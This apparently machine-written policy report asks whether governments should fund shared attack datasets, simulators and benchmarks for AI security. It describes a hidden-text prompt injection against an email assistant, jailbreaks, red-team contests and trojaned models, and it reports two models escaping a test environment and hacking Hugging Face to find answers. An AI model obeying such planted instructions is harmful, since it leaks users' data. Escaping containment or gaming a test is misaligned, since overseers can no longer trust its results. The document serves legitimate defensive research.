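# Public funding of shared datasets, attack simulators and benchmarks for AI security

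## What are attack datasets, attack simulators and benchmarks for AI security?

Attack datasets, attack simulators and benchmarks are tools for testing AI security. An attack dataset is a labelled collection of attacks, attempted attacks or incidents, often with harmless examples for comparison. An attack simulator is software that launches attacks on a test target, or a simulated target that people can attack safely. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare how different systems perform. A testbed combines data, a simulated environment and scoring in one package that outsiders can use to run tests.

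Attack datasets, attack simulators and benchmarks take skilled people and a lot of time to build. Copying them costs very little, so a second user can often get for free what the first user paid for. This raises the question of whether governments should pay for them. The answer depends on what "AI security" means, and people use the phrase for three jobs with different customers.

### Three meanings of "AI security"

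A decade ago, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), AI security meant studying how to fool limited programs, such as image classifiers and fraud detectors, with doctored inputs or corrupted training data. The term broadened with the arrival of large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind today's chatbots. *AI Security Priorities* applies it to guarding model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), to testing whether models add to the risk of cyberattacks, to AI tools for defenders, and to containing AI agents that might turn malicious. An agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can act as well as answer.

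For deciding what to build, three senses matter:

1. Protecting AI systems from attack.
2. Measuring how well AI can attack other systems.
3. Using AI for cyber defence.

Official usage comes close to this. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the field into "Secure", "Defend" and "Thwart". "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, and "Defend" covers using AI for defence. "Thwart" covers building resilience against attackers who use AI, and anyone doing that would first want to know how well AI can attack. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), a white paper on research funding, uses "AI security" more narrowly, to mean only the protection of the AI system itself.

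US agencies have also recently begun to use "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) in October 2026, uses the new term. It also refers to NIST's AI evaluation centre, previously CAISI, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of attacks on "Agentic SI Systems". The catalogue continues an older series on AI, so the change seems to be mostly in vocabulary.

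The three senses are easy to confuse, and anyone who confuses them may rely on the wrong test. For example, two benchmarks could both fairly be labelled "AI security" when one gives a model a few hundred emails with hidden instructions and counts how often it obeys them, and the other gives a model a practice network and measures how far it breaks in. A company about to connect an assistant to its staff's email needs the email test. The network test would be almost no use to it, because a model may obey a stranger's email whether or not it is good at breaking into networks. Governments and network defenders need the network test, because it gives them warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), was meant to provide that warning. It compared models that anyone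 can download with the best models that companies keep on their own servers, and put the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, which is roughly the time defenders have to prepare.

Tests of AI for cyber defence often look like tests of AI for cyber attack, because finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it.

### One email, followed through all three

Suppose an office worker uses an AI assistant that can read mail, look at a calendar and send messages. A caterer emails the worker about Thursday's lunch. The email contains a menu, followed by a line in white text on a white background that instructs any assistant reading it to send the week's calendar to an outside address. When the worker asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the hidden line along with everything else and may send the calendar.

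Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads. David C dates the term to 2022 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He attributes the flaw to developers joining their own instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt, although language models enforce no security boundary between the two. NIST (2025) had likened the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack that slips database commands into a web form, but David C warns that this comparison can lead developers to defences that fail. Their practical conclusions are similar, however. NIST found that no current defence gives full protection, and suggested that designers assume such attacks remain possible wherever a model processes untrusted material. Developers therefore need to test their systems repeatedly.

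An attack dataset stores the caterer's email as a record containing its full text, a label marking it as an attack, the method (concealed text), the aim (leaking private data) and perhaps a note of which assistants obeyed it and when. The dataset also includes an ordinary email from another caterer, labelled "harmless", which contains the sentence "please forward this to whoever handles allergies". Harmless examples like this are important because legitimate mail is full of instructions, and a filter that blocked every email containing instructions would stop the attack but make the mailbox unusable.

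A simulator shows what an assistant would do with a set of emails, which a file of those emails alone cannot. The developer builds a mock inbox: invented messages, a fake calendar, and imitation tools for reading and sending mail that deliver nothing. Each run starts from the same inbox. The software inserts the caterer's email, passes on the worker's request for a summary, and logs every tool the assistant calls. A short program then checks the fake outbox, and if the calendar is there, the attack worked. AgentDojo, a public framework on NIST's list of security benchmarks, tests agents in a similar way, with the attack arriving in data that a tool returns.

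To make a benchmark, the developer fixes the cases and the rule for scoring them. Suppose there are 200 such emails, the assistant faces each one five times, and 150 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal, is 15 per cent. But a real attacker may send the same email five times and need only one success. If every attempt has the same independent 15 per cent chance, the attacker gets through with probability 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56 per cent. If instead 30 of the emails work every time and the other 170 never do, an attacker who picks an email at random still has only a 15 per cent chance after five tries. The same results can therefore give quite different headline figures depending on how successes are counted, so a benchmark has to specify the counting rule exactly. The rule should also count how many ordinary requests the assistant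 completes, because an assistant that refuses to open any mail has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

Anyone can add new emails to the dataset, and the mock inbox can use them. The benchmark's test cases have to stay the same so that scores can be compared from year to year. Because attackers can change their methods in the meantime, the benchmark can become outdated sooner than the dataset or the mock inbox.

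### Jailbreaks, red teams, flags and ranges

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker is usually the user, typing directly to the model, whereas in the email case a third party plants the attack and the user is the victim.

Red teaming means making authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses. A red team might write the caterer's email by hand, watch it fail, and try another wording. If the team knows which filter protects the inbox and writes the email to get past it, the attempt is an adaptive attack, which is usually a much harder test than any collection of old emails.

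Capture-the-flag exercises come from human hacking competitions. The organisers hide a short string of text, the flag, inside a deliberately flawed program or website, and competitors prove that they broke in by producing it. The format suits AI testing because a computer can check the answer. AISI's "narrow cyber tasks" cover the kinds of skills tested in these competitions, including cryptography, web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI has 96 of these tasks, at four levels from technical non-expert to expert.

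A cyber range is a larger environment, an isolated network of machines that engineers build for others to attack or defend. AISI links the weaknesses in its ranges so that a model has to plan and carry out a long attack instead of solving one puzzle. AISI notes that its ranges lack the active defenders a well-protected company would have.

### Who would use a shared version

AI developers want many new attacks, early enough to fix the weaknesses they find before release. They also want to train on attacks, which conflicts with everyone else's interests because once test cases enter a model's training data, its score rises whether or not it has become safer. This problem is known as contamination.

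Companies that deploy AI want something like a buyer's guide, but many have none. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which 66 per cent of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year, while 37 per cent had a process for checking the security of AI tools before deployment. Buyers also want test cases that resemble their own work, since a hospital receives different emails from a law firm.

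Academics want results that others can check. NIST complained in 2025 that papers on defences use such different assumptions and methods that their results are "routinely incomparable". Researchers told the Paris Peace Forum that tests of AI's ability to carry out attacks have much the same problem. They added that they lack computing power and depend on access to models, which developers can withdraw. One of them, an independent researcher in Switzerland, asked for a "shared, governed substrate" on which to run studies. The word "governed" suggests that even some researchers do not want everything to be public.

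Insurers have only a short history of claims to use when pricing cover against AI failures. Test scores can substitute for that history only if they track losses, and a test that ranks ten assistants correctly may still not predict how large the losses from the worst one will be.

Regulators want evidence that does not come from the company under scrutiny. The Paris Peace Forum paper describes most governments as dependent on developers' goodwill even to understand the risk, which is hard to dispute for countries without a testing institute. Regulators also need to know whether a system stays secure over time. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that showing that someone can bypass a model in a laboratory matters less than knowing whether the model withstands attacks that people reuse, adapt and improve. It proposes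 measures including shared benchmarks and testing environments across countries.

Attackers can use published datasets and simulators too. A record of which wording fooled which assistant gives them material to reuse, and a free simulator lets them practise unobserved. How much they would gain depends on what they already have. Gekker and colleagues write that state-backed attackers share tools and methods while defenders often work in isolation. If so, publication would help defenders more. But the claim is broad, and three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming and, as they disclose, may profit if others adopt the paper's recommendations.

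### Rivalry, excludability and the policy question

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, as with a sandwich. They call it excludable if the supplier can keep out people who do not pay, as a cinema can. A public good, such as street lighting, is neither rival nor excludable. A film in a half-empty cinema is a club good, because many people can watch it at once but those without tickets can be kept out. The term "public good" does not imply that a good is beneficial, so a free library of working attacks could be one and still do harm.

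An attack dataset on an open website is close to a pure public good, since anyone can download it without leaving less for others. If the owner puts the same file behind a login for vetted researchers, it becomes a club good. The owner can largely choose whether to exclude people, but nobody can recall a file once strangers have copied it. Simulator code can also be copied freely, but a hosted cyber range runs on a limited number of machines, so at busy times one team's session keeps another waiting. Benchmarks look non-rival because reading the questions doesn't use them up, but heavy or careless use can make them less useful. If a developer trains on the questions, for example, the scores lose meaning for everyone else.

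A white paper by the Paris Peace Forum and its research partner calls trusted evidence on AI-enabled cyber risk "a public good worth funding together". Published evidence fits the definition of a public good, unlike classified evidence. The white paper also describes a US benchmarking process, created in June 2026, whose findings the National Security Agency shares only as it sees fit. Some secrecy may be justified. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) describes the tension between sharing advances in safety and limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities.

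The policy question is whether governments should pay to build and maintain shared attack datasets, simulators and benchmarks, and if so, whom they should let use which parts. ARI, a US advocacy group, argues that checking of AI systems lags behind the risks because of a market failure, and that federal money can supply what philanthropy cannot. It cites biomedical research as a precedent, where it credits public funding with increasing patents without crowding out private investment. The precedent fits only partly, because a patent lets its holder exclude rivals, which gave companies a reason to invest after the government did. An open benchmark gives them no such advantage, so the need for subsidy is more plausible, but private investment is less likely to follow.

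Many of these datasets and tools already exist and are free to use. NIST's 2025 list includes six public datasets for jailbreaks and harmful requests, as well as AgentDojo and two open-source testing tools, Garak and PyRIT. Another jailbreak dataset would be a poor use of public money. The money would be better spent, if at all, on what companies, universities and volunteers have too little reason to build or maintain.

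## Why might the market supply too little of them?

In 1954 the American economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a society should buy. With an ordinary good such as bread, each shopper stops buying when another loaf is worth less than its price. With a public good everyone uses the same unit at once, so the value of one more unit is the sum of what it is worth to all of them. Samuelson's condition is that supply should grow until this sum has fallen to the cost of the last unit:

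MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

MB₁ is the marginal benefit to user 1, the value to that user of one more unit, and so on for all n users. MC is the marginal cost of producing that unit. A user acting alone counts only its own benefit, so it buys too little.

### A dataset worth three times its cost

Suppose a labelled dataset of attacks on email assistants costs £1 million to build and is worth £50,000 to each of 60 organisations. Together they value it at £3 million, so building it would leave them £2 million better off. But none of them will spend £1 million on something worth £50,000 to it.

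The 60 organisations could split the cost, each paying £16,667 and ending up £33,333 ahead. But an organisation that stays out while the others pay ends up £50,000 ahead, so each has a reason to stay out. A group of 21 could still afford the dataset at £47,619 each, but they would gain only £2,381 apiece while the other 39 got it for free, so few organisations would volunteer to be among the 21. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives a version with two people and a radio station, in which each does best by leaving the other to pay, so neither pays.

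The dataset is worth building because its £3 million benefit exceeds its £1 million cost, but the builder must also decide how big to make it. The builder should keep adding data as long as the next batch is worth more to all the organisations together than it costs. Suppose the dataset comes in ten batches costing £100,000 each. Later attacks increasingly resemble earlier ones, so the first batch is worth £9,500 to each organisation, the next £8,500, and so on down to £500 for the tenth, which still adds up to £50,000. Across 60 organisations, the eighth batch is worth £150,000 and the ninth £90,000, so the builder should stop at eight. No single organisation would buy even the first batch, because it would pay £100,000 for something worth £9,500 to it.

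In practice nobody knows the £50,000 figure. *The Economist as Social Physician*, Hammond's history of Samuelson's work on public goods, recounts that Samuelson recognised that users can hide what a public good is worth to them and hope that others will pay. He offered no workable way to prevent this. A government that surveyed the 60 organisations would probably get low figures if the answers determined what they paid, and high ones if taxpayers were paying.

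But people free-ride less than the theory predicts. In the laboratory games that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, players typically contribute 40 to 60 per cent of the amount that would be best for the group. Contributions fall as the game is repeated, so support might also fall for a dataset that needs new attacks every year. The builder could collect pledges and start work only if they reached £1 million, so that nobody paid for a half-built dataset. In some experiments, people contributed more when the threshold was higher, but the group was less likely to reach it.

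### Which parts are public goods?

The example assumes that the builder cannot exclude organisations that don't pay. A seller that required a licence and a login could charge all 60 organisations £40,000 each and collect £2.4 million for an outlay of £1 million. An attack dataset sold this way is a club good, and the market can supply it.

Charging for the data can also exclude organisations that would benefit from it. Suppose 30 of the organisations value the data at £90,000 each and the other 30, perhaps charities and small firms, value it at £10,000 each. The seller earns the most by charging £90,000, which excludes the second group. Those organisations lose £300,000 of benefit in total, although supplying them would have cost almost nothing. This is the usual objection to excluding people from a pure public good, which *Pure and Impure Public Goods* describes as one that can take additional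 consumers at zero marginal cost.

Even when a simulator's code is free, someone has to pay for the computing power used in each run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the price of running SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. The average stayed roughly constant, but for some models the price of a single evaluation rose to thousands of dollars, a heavy burden for a small academic group. Users with little money may therefore be unable to run a free simulator. This problem differs from free-riding, because whoever runs the test pays for the run.

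Anyone can use a published benchmark, but it loses value as developers train on it, so each use may make it slightly less useful to others. Economists call goods like this, including fisheries, common-pool resources.

| What is shared | Does use leave less for others? | Can the supplier exclude people? | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack dataset on an open website | No | No | Public good |
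| Attack dataset under licence | No | Yes, until a copy leaks | Club good |
| Simulator code on an open website | No | No | Public good |
| Time on a hosted cyber range | Yes, when it is busy | Yes | Club good, or private good when full |
| Published benchmark | Yes, as answers spread | No | Common-pool resource |
| Sequestered test (the data stay with the tester) | Much more slowly | Yes | Club good |

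Samuelson's critics raised similar mixed cases, objecting that roads, libraries and hospitals did not fit his definition. Hammond reports that Samuelson conceded the point and called most government activities blends of the public and the private. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a suggestion that free public provision may itself turn a good into a public one, because private suppliers then have no reason to develop ways of charging for it. A government that gave away a good attack dataset might put the sellers of licensed ones out of business.

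### Benefits that fall on outsiders

When a company tests its email assistant and fixes the flaws it finds, some of the benefit goes to other people. For example, a hidden instruction might have made the assistant leak a calendar that lists clients' names and movements. The company has no commercial reason to take full account of those clients' safety.

Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, modelled this kind of spillover for computer systems that depend on several parties' efforts. Party i puts in effort xᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit, and gains vᵢ if the system works. With two parties, its expected payoff is

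P(F(x₁, x₂)) vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

where P is the probability that the system works and F is the rule for combining the efforts. Varian compared three rules: reliability may depend on the sum of the efforts ("total effort"), on the smallest ("weakest link") or on the largest ("best shot").

An example with invented numbers illustrates the total-effort case. Suppose the chance of failure is e^(−X), where X is everyone's effort added together, and each party values a working system at 10 and pays 1 per unit of effort. A party acting alone stops adding effort when 10e^(−X) = 1, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of failure. Ten parties acting together stop when 100e^(−X) = 1, which leaves a 1 per cent chance. If the ten act separately, the chance is still 10 per cent, because none of them gains by adding more once total effort reaches that point. With 100 parties, the chance is 0.1 per cent if they act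 together and still 10 per cent if they act separately.

Under the weakest-link rule, by contrast, identical parties have no such shortfall. Extra effort is wasted unless everyone matches it, so no party can rely on the others' work instead of its own. If their costs differ, the party with the least to gain per pound spent determines how much effort everyone makes.

Pooled attack records are close to a total-effort good, since each new record adds something. Benchmarks are closer to a best-shot good, because one good benchmark serves everybody and ten poor ones can't replace it. A chain of companies whose assistants read one another's messages may be only as safe as the most careless of them. A free simulator could help in that case by making testing cheaper for the company least inclined to do it.

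Besides subsidies, fines and liability rules can also increase effort on security. Varian shows that in the total-effort case, the right amount of effort results from fining the party that can prevent failure at the lowest cost an amount equal to the losses of others. The weakest-link case needs a negligence rule, which makes parties liable only if they fall below a set standard of care. Either approach could lead a company to test its assistant, but neither would give it a reason to share the tests.

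A company that shares a record of a successful attack gives its customers a reason to leave, while most of the benefit goes to other companies running similar assistants. Companies therefore have a clear motive to stay silent, but the effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the attacks they don't disclose. There is better evidence about defences. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) cites a review whose writers knew of no industry defences against several ways of copying a model, and notes that companies may well have defences they do not publish.

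Companies do sometimes disclose security incidents. ARI's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* describes how OpenAI announced in July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. But it would have been hard to keep quiet when the victim was another company, and an announcement is much less useful to defenders than the logs with each step labelled.

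### Scarce experts

Money may not be enough if few people can write good tests. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that this is the main constraint on measuring the most capable AI systems. A question that every leading model answers correctly cannot rank them, and neither can one that they all get wrong. In their model a question's power to tell systems apart is

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

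Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the leading models, and φ is a function that peaks when the two are equal. The exposure z runs from 0, for a question no developer has seen, to 1, for one that developers have fully prepared for. As c rises, the useful questions are increasingly the hardest ones, which only a few specialists can write and check. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises at an increasing rate with its difficulty, so each improvement in the models makes the benchmark more expensive to renew.

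They combine this with the public-goods problem, in which a private producer captures only a share α of the value that a valid benchmark creates, and invests until α times the marginal value equals the marginal cost. In the dataset example, α would be 1/60 for an organisation that paid for everything and gave the data away, and 0.8 for the seller that charged all 60 organisations £40,000 each. Companies still need to test their products, so many do it privately and repeat much of each other's work.

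The evidence for scarcity comes from micro1, a company that supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation. In its records, which cover more than 1,000 people, the pay premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This suggests that people who can do the hard tasks are scarce. But the professionals worked in law, medicine, engineering and finance, and high pay also attracts more supply. Esposito and Zhang list the value of α as an open question, so the size of the underinvestment is unknown.

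Security may be somewhat easier to benchmark than law or medicine. A program can check whether an agent has captured a flag, without a panel of experts, and newly discovered flaws in real software keep supplying difficult tasks. Judging whether an analyst responded sensibly to an ambiguous alert is more like the cases Esposito and Zhang have in mind.

### What companies and volunteers already release

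Many free tools already exist, so these arguments are incomplete. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a paper on the cost of security agents, cites Cybench and NYU CTF Bench, two sets of capture-the-flag tasks; BountyBench, which covers attack and defence on real systems; and ExCyTIn-Bench, which covers threat investigation. *DefenderBench* (2025) introduced a toolkit that covers offence, defence and general security knowledge. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, sorts the benchmarks it found into offensive, defensive and general groups, and these benchmarks include Meta's CyberSecEval 4.

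In 2024 *SafetyPrompts*, a review of open datasets for testing and improving the safety of language models, already described an "abundance" of them. Developers' release reports and popular benchmarks used only a small fraction. But most of the datasets came from universities, and taxpayers fund a good deal of academic work, so the abundance is weak evidence that the market supplied them.

Companies have their own reasons to give such resources away. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* uses the term "privileged group" for actors that gain enough from a public good to provide it regardless of what others do. If the £1 million dataset were worth £1.2 million to one large developer, that developer would build it and might not mind sharing it. A company can also offer a free good alongside something it sells. For example, a security firm might release a basic scanner and charge for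 help with the results. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) adds that a company can learn which AI systems do best at its own tasks by publishing its internal benchmark.

Public money could displace some of this effort. Studies of American public radio cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy found that each dollar of government support reduced private contributions by 12 to 19 cents. If the same were true of attack datasets, a subsidy would still add far more than it displaced, but AI companies may respond to public funding differently from radio listeners.

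The market, universities and volunteers together seem to supply enough datasets and benchmarks overall, but shortages of particular kinds are easier to find.

### Upkeep

Researchers can publish a new benchmark, but they get much less credit for repairing one, even though the repair is as much a public good as the benchmark itself. If 60 users each spend four hours fixing a fault that one maintainer could have fixed for everyone, the repair takes 240 hours of work instead of four.

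In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to run the code of the 31 language-model safety benchmarks published between November 2022 and November 2024, which covered prompt injection, jailbreaks and hallucination (confident falsehoods). Only 39 per cent ran without modification, and 16 per cent had flawless installation guides. Researchers cited a benchmark more if its authors were prominent or its code ran at once, but not if the code was better written. Even so, the benchmarks were maintained more actively than other work on the same topics, and 87 per cent had accessible code, against 44 per cent of other papers.

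Benchmarks need upkeep even when they are carefully checked before release. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for coding agents, was reviewed by people and tested for ways to cheat before its launch, but within months users had filed more than 50 reports of defects. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that 28 tasks needed repair. In 43 per cent of those, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website. After the repairs, some agents' scores rose by more than ten percentage points and some agents moved by up to three places in the ranking, though the overall order changed little. Cyber ranges, which contain whole networks of software, presumably go out of date in similar ways.

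AI is making this work cheaper. Buchanan and colleagues used agents to look for defects. The agents found 71 per cent of the tasks that needed repair, and 57 per cent of the tasks they flagged did need it. Human maintainers still had to decide what each task was supposed to measure.

*On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* reports that there is no agreement yet on who maintains benchmarks or pays for the computing power. In medicine, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) found that 45 of 56 language-model benchmarks had no clear maintenance plan, although 55 gave the public access to their materials. Poor upkeep doesn't prove that nobody is paying for it, since a paid maintainer can be slow too.

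### Independence

AI developers will pay for tests that make their products look good. Companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to top the ARC-AGI benchmark, according to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025). Watney (2023) told a US congressional committee in *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?* that AI labs tend to publicise benchmarks that flatter their models, or create new ones, which makes it hard to compare different companies' results.

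Esposito and Zhang conclude that the market can produce too few independent benchmarks and too many flattering ones at the same time. A company can make its product look secure without falsifying anything. For example, if its assistant resists instructions hidden in text but obeys those hidden in images, the company can publish a thorough benchmark that covers only text. Companies gain more from such choices when sales or regulation depend more heavily on the score. This is an argument from incentives, and neither Esposito and Zhang nor Watney measured how often companies do this. Still, it means the number of benchmarks is a poor guide to whether buyers have evidence they can trust.

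### Defensive data

Research on AI security also leans towards attack. Zhang collected 16 "systematisation of knowledge" papers, which are long reviews of a research area, and manually sorted the works they cited. A paper counted as attack if its main contribution was a way to exploit a weakness, and as defence if it was a way to prevent, detect or limit one. After removing duplicates, Zhang had 644 attack and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 to 1 in security conferences and journals and 1.12 to 1 in AI venues. Zhang also counted the papers cited in 21 other surveys. The ratio of attack to defence papers could be calculated for 15 of them, and it averaged 2.15, ranging from 0.3 to 5.1.

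The headline ratio depends heavily on which reviews are in the sample. Before duplicates are removed, Zhang's counts for the separate reviews add up to 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, or 1.40 to 1. Without one review of attacks on image classifiers and similar systems, which cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, the ratio falls to 1.10. Without a review of defences that come with mathematical guarantees, it rises to 1.92. The lean towards attack is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. Zhang also left out papers whose main contribution was a benchmark or dataset, so the ratios don't directly measure how many benchmarks and datasets serve defenders.

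Zhang's explanation is more useful here than the ratio. A researcher only has to break one system once to publish an attack, but a defence has to withstand many attacks, including adaptive ones, without making the system slow or useless, and another researcher may soon break it anyway. One reply is that a young field should map the threats before it tries to stop them. Zhang accepts this for some areas, but in others, such as doctored images, researchers have been cataloguing attacks for years. Another reply is that plenty of defences exist and the hard part is putting them into working products. If so, funding realistic tests and their maintenance may do more good than funding new defence papers.

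Studies of cybersecurity benchmarks point to the same gap in defensive operations. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) found several benchmarks for offence and for knowledge of threats, but limited coverage of incident response, the work of dealing with an attack under way. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) said that the use of structured AI agents in defensive operations was underexplored. Both papers introduce benchmarks meant to fill the gap, which gave some reason to emphasise it. But the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), which presents a model rather than a benchmark, sorted common cybersecurity tests by topic and also found too little on security operations, the daily work of watching a network.

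The market may supply too few of these resources partly because the organisations that hold the necessary data have little to gain from sharing them. A researcher can invent an attack in a laboratory and publish it the same week, but a realistic test for defenders also needs ordinary emails, network logs and records of analysts' decisions. A university can write the hostile emails itself, but it has to get harmless ones from an organisation such as a hospital, which has to protect its patients' privacy.

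## What is in the shared attack datasets, and what is missing?

The largest public attack datasets hold attacks that people wrote for competitions, or flaws that researchers planted in test systems. Records of real incidents are scarce, and so are harmless examples from real organisations, largely because of how people build these datasets. LLMail-Inject, a collection of hostile emails that Microsoft released, is a useful example because its makers documented nearly every step of building it.

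### Building a dataset of hostile emails

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest held in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant much like the one in the caterer example. To succeed, an email had to reach the assistant, get past any defence in place and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. The organisers explained in general terms how the defences worked and did not penalise failed attempts, so participants could keep adapting their attacks. The 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, and fewer than 1 per cent of those in the first phase succeeded.

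Nearly every attack in LLMail-Inject tries to make an assistant send an email. The contest rewarded that aim because its organisers wanted enough attacks against each of 64 combinations of task, model and defence. A detector trained on these attacks might miss an email that asks the assistant to delete something. To test how well the attacks could be adapted to other aims, the researchers had a language model rewrite successful ones and tried them on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The rewritten attacks worked 45 per cent of the time when the aim was to delete calendar entries and 28 per cent when it was to upload a file, compared with 58 per cent for the original task. The data are therefore also useful for attacks with other aims, though less so than for sending email.

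The emails had to be labelled because some participants sent harmless ones just to see how a defence would react. If the assistant tried to send a message, the researchers counted the email as an attack, which gave them about 29,000 different emails with reliable labels. A language model labelled most of the rest. The researchers checked 200 of its labels by hand and agreed with 198. In the other two cases, the model had missed very indirect attacks. The 1 per cent error rate is low, but a detector trained on these labels could learn to miss the subtlest attacks. The model also marked about 38,000 emails as unclear, and some of those are probably attacks.

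Participants often tried one email against several defences, and removing exact copies cut the collection to 208,095 emails. Near copies are harder to remove. If a team changes three words and submits again, one version may end up in a detector's training data and the other in its test data. The detector can then pass the test by memorising the first version. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest splitting the data by team or by phase, so that a team's variations stay together. Splitting by phase also gives a harder test. In the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. The first version of Microsoft's text classifier caught 60 per cent of the first-phase emails that had triggered the assistant's email tool, but only 42.5 per cent of those from the second phase.

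Privacy was easy to protect because the emails were invented and the published records identify teams only by a code. A company that released real mail would have to remove names, addresses and anything else that might identify someone, and it could easily remove useful evidence too. For example, the sender's address is personal data, but it may also be the best clue that an email is hostile.

Licensing LLMail-Inject was also simple, because participants agreed to publication when they entered. Microsoft released the dataset under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Attacks gathered from forums and other people's websites come with no such agreement, and a cautious company may refuse to use them. Microsoft plans to fix errors in LLMail-Inject but not to add new attacks. Any future contest would produce a separate dataset, so this one will remain a record of what worked in late 2024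 and early 2025.

### A larger contest with less public data

In March and April 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a bigger competition with AISI, in which people attacked AI agents in simulated roles, such as a clerk with access to medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, with more than 62,000 successful attacks. Prizes totalled $171,800.

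The paper reports an overall attack success rate of 12.7 per cent, which is the number of successes divided by the number of user sessions. A session could include many attempts, and the rate per attempt was about 3.4 per cent. Per session, attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly to the agent. This supports the concern about emails and web pages, although participants chose which kind of attack to try and where.

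An AI system judged each attempt first, and experts from government institutes could review its decision on appeal. Participants had good reason to appeal rejected attacks but not wrongly accepted ones, so the count of successes is probably somewhat too high. Zou and colleagues applied a stricter automatic judge before selecting 4,700 attacks for a benchmark. They planned to keep its leaderboard private and refresh it through later competitions, to stop developers from tuning their models to known attacks.

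Gray Swan held later competition rounds on prompt injection from late 2025 to August 2026, in partnership with AISI, CAISSI and several leading developers, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). But Abdelnabi and colleagues write that the dataset from the 2025 competition is not public. Gray Swan and its partners therefore have a regular supply of new attacks, while a small company that wants a large free collection has to rely on older ones such as LLMail-Inject.

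### Deliberately corrupted models

Some attacks happen before anyone uses the model. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model and can set off with a trigger. For example, an image classifier may identify traffic signs correctly but misclassify any sign that has a small coloured shape on it. A buyer who tests the model on ordinary signs won't detect the trojan.

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme to find out whether buyers could detect such models. The programme's dataset consists of 19,264 whole models, about half with trojans, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). They range from tiny networks that inspect files for malware to language models with up to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

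For most rounds of testing, the programme divided the models into three sets. Research teams received the training set and sent their detectors to NIST, which ran them on a secret test set, using machines cut off from the internet. NIST also kept a second secret set, the holdout, because a team that submits many times can gradually learn about the test set from its scores. In a 2021 image-classification round, several detectors did much better on the training set than on the test set, so the teams had fitted them too closely to the public examples. But the detectors did about as well on the holdout as on the test set, which suggests that the teams had not worked out the answers to the test set.

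The researchers planted the trojans themselves, so they knew which models to label as trojaned, but they couldn't be sure that the others were free of similar weaknesses. A model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to associate grass with cows, and an attacker could exploit that much like a trojan. False alarms on models that nobody had tampered with remained a problem throughout the programme.

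The choice of examples also made some detectors look better than they were. For one language-model round, the programme accepted only trojans that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. Four teams' detectors scored perfectly on the test set. When researchers tried them on 12 models with less reliable trojans, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and in a similar experiment with question-answering models most detectors lost little accuracy. Still, an attacker may be content with a trojan that works occasionally, especially in a product with millions of users.

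*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), a paper from outside the programme, used TrojAI to test a new detector. According to the paper, all three sets can be downloaded under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. Reese and colleagues got less outside participation than they had hoped for, but say researchers around the world have used the data.

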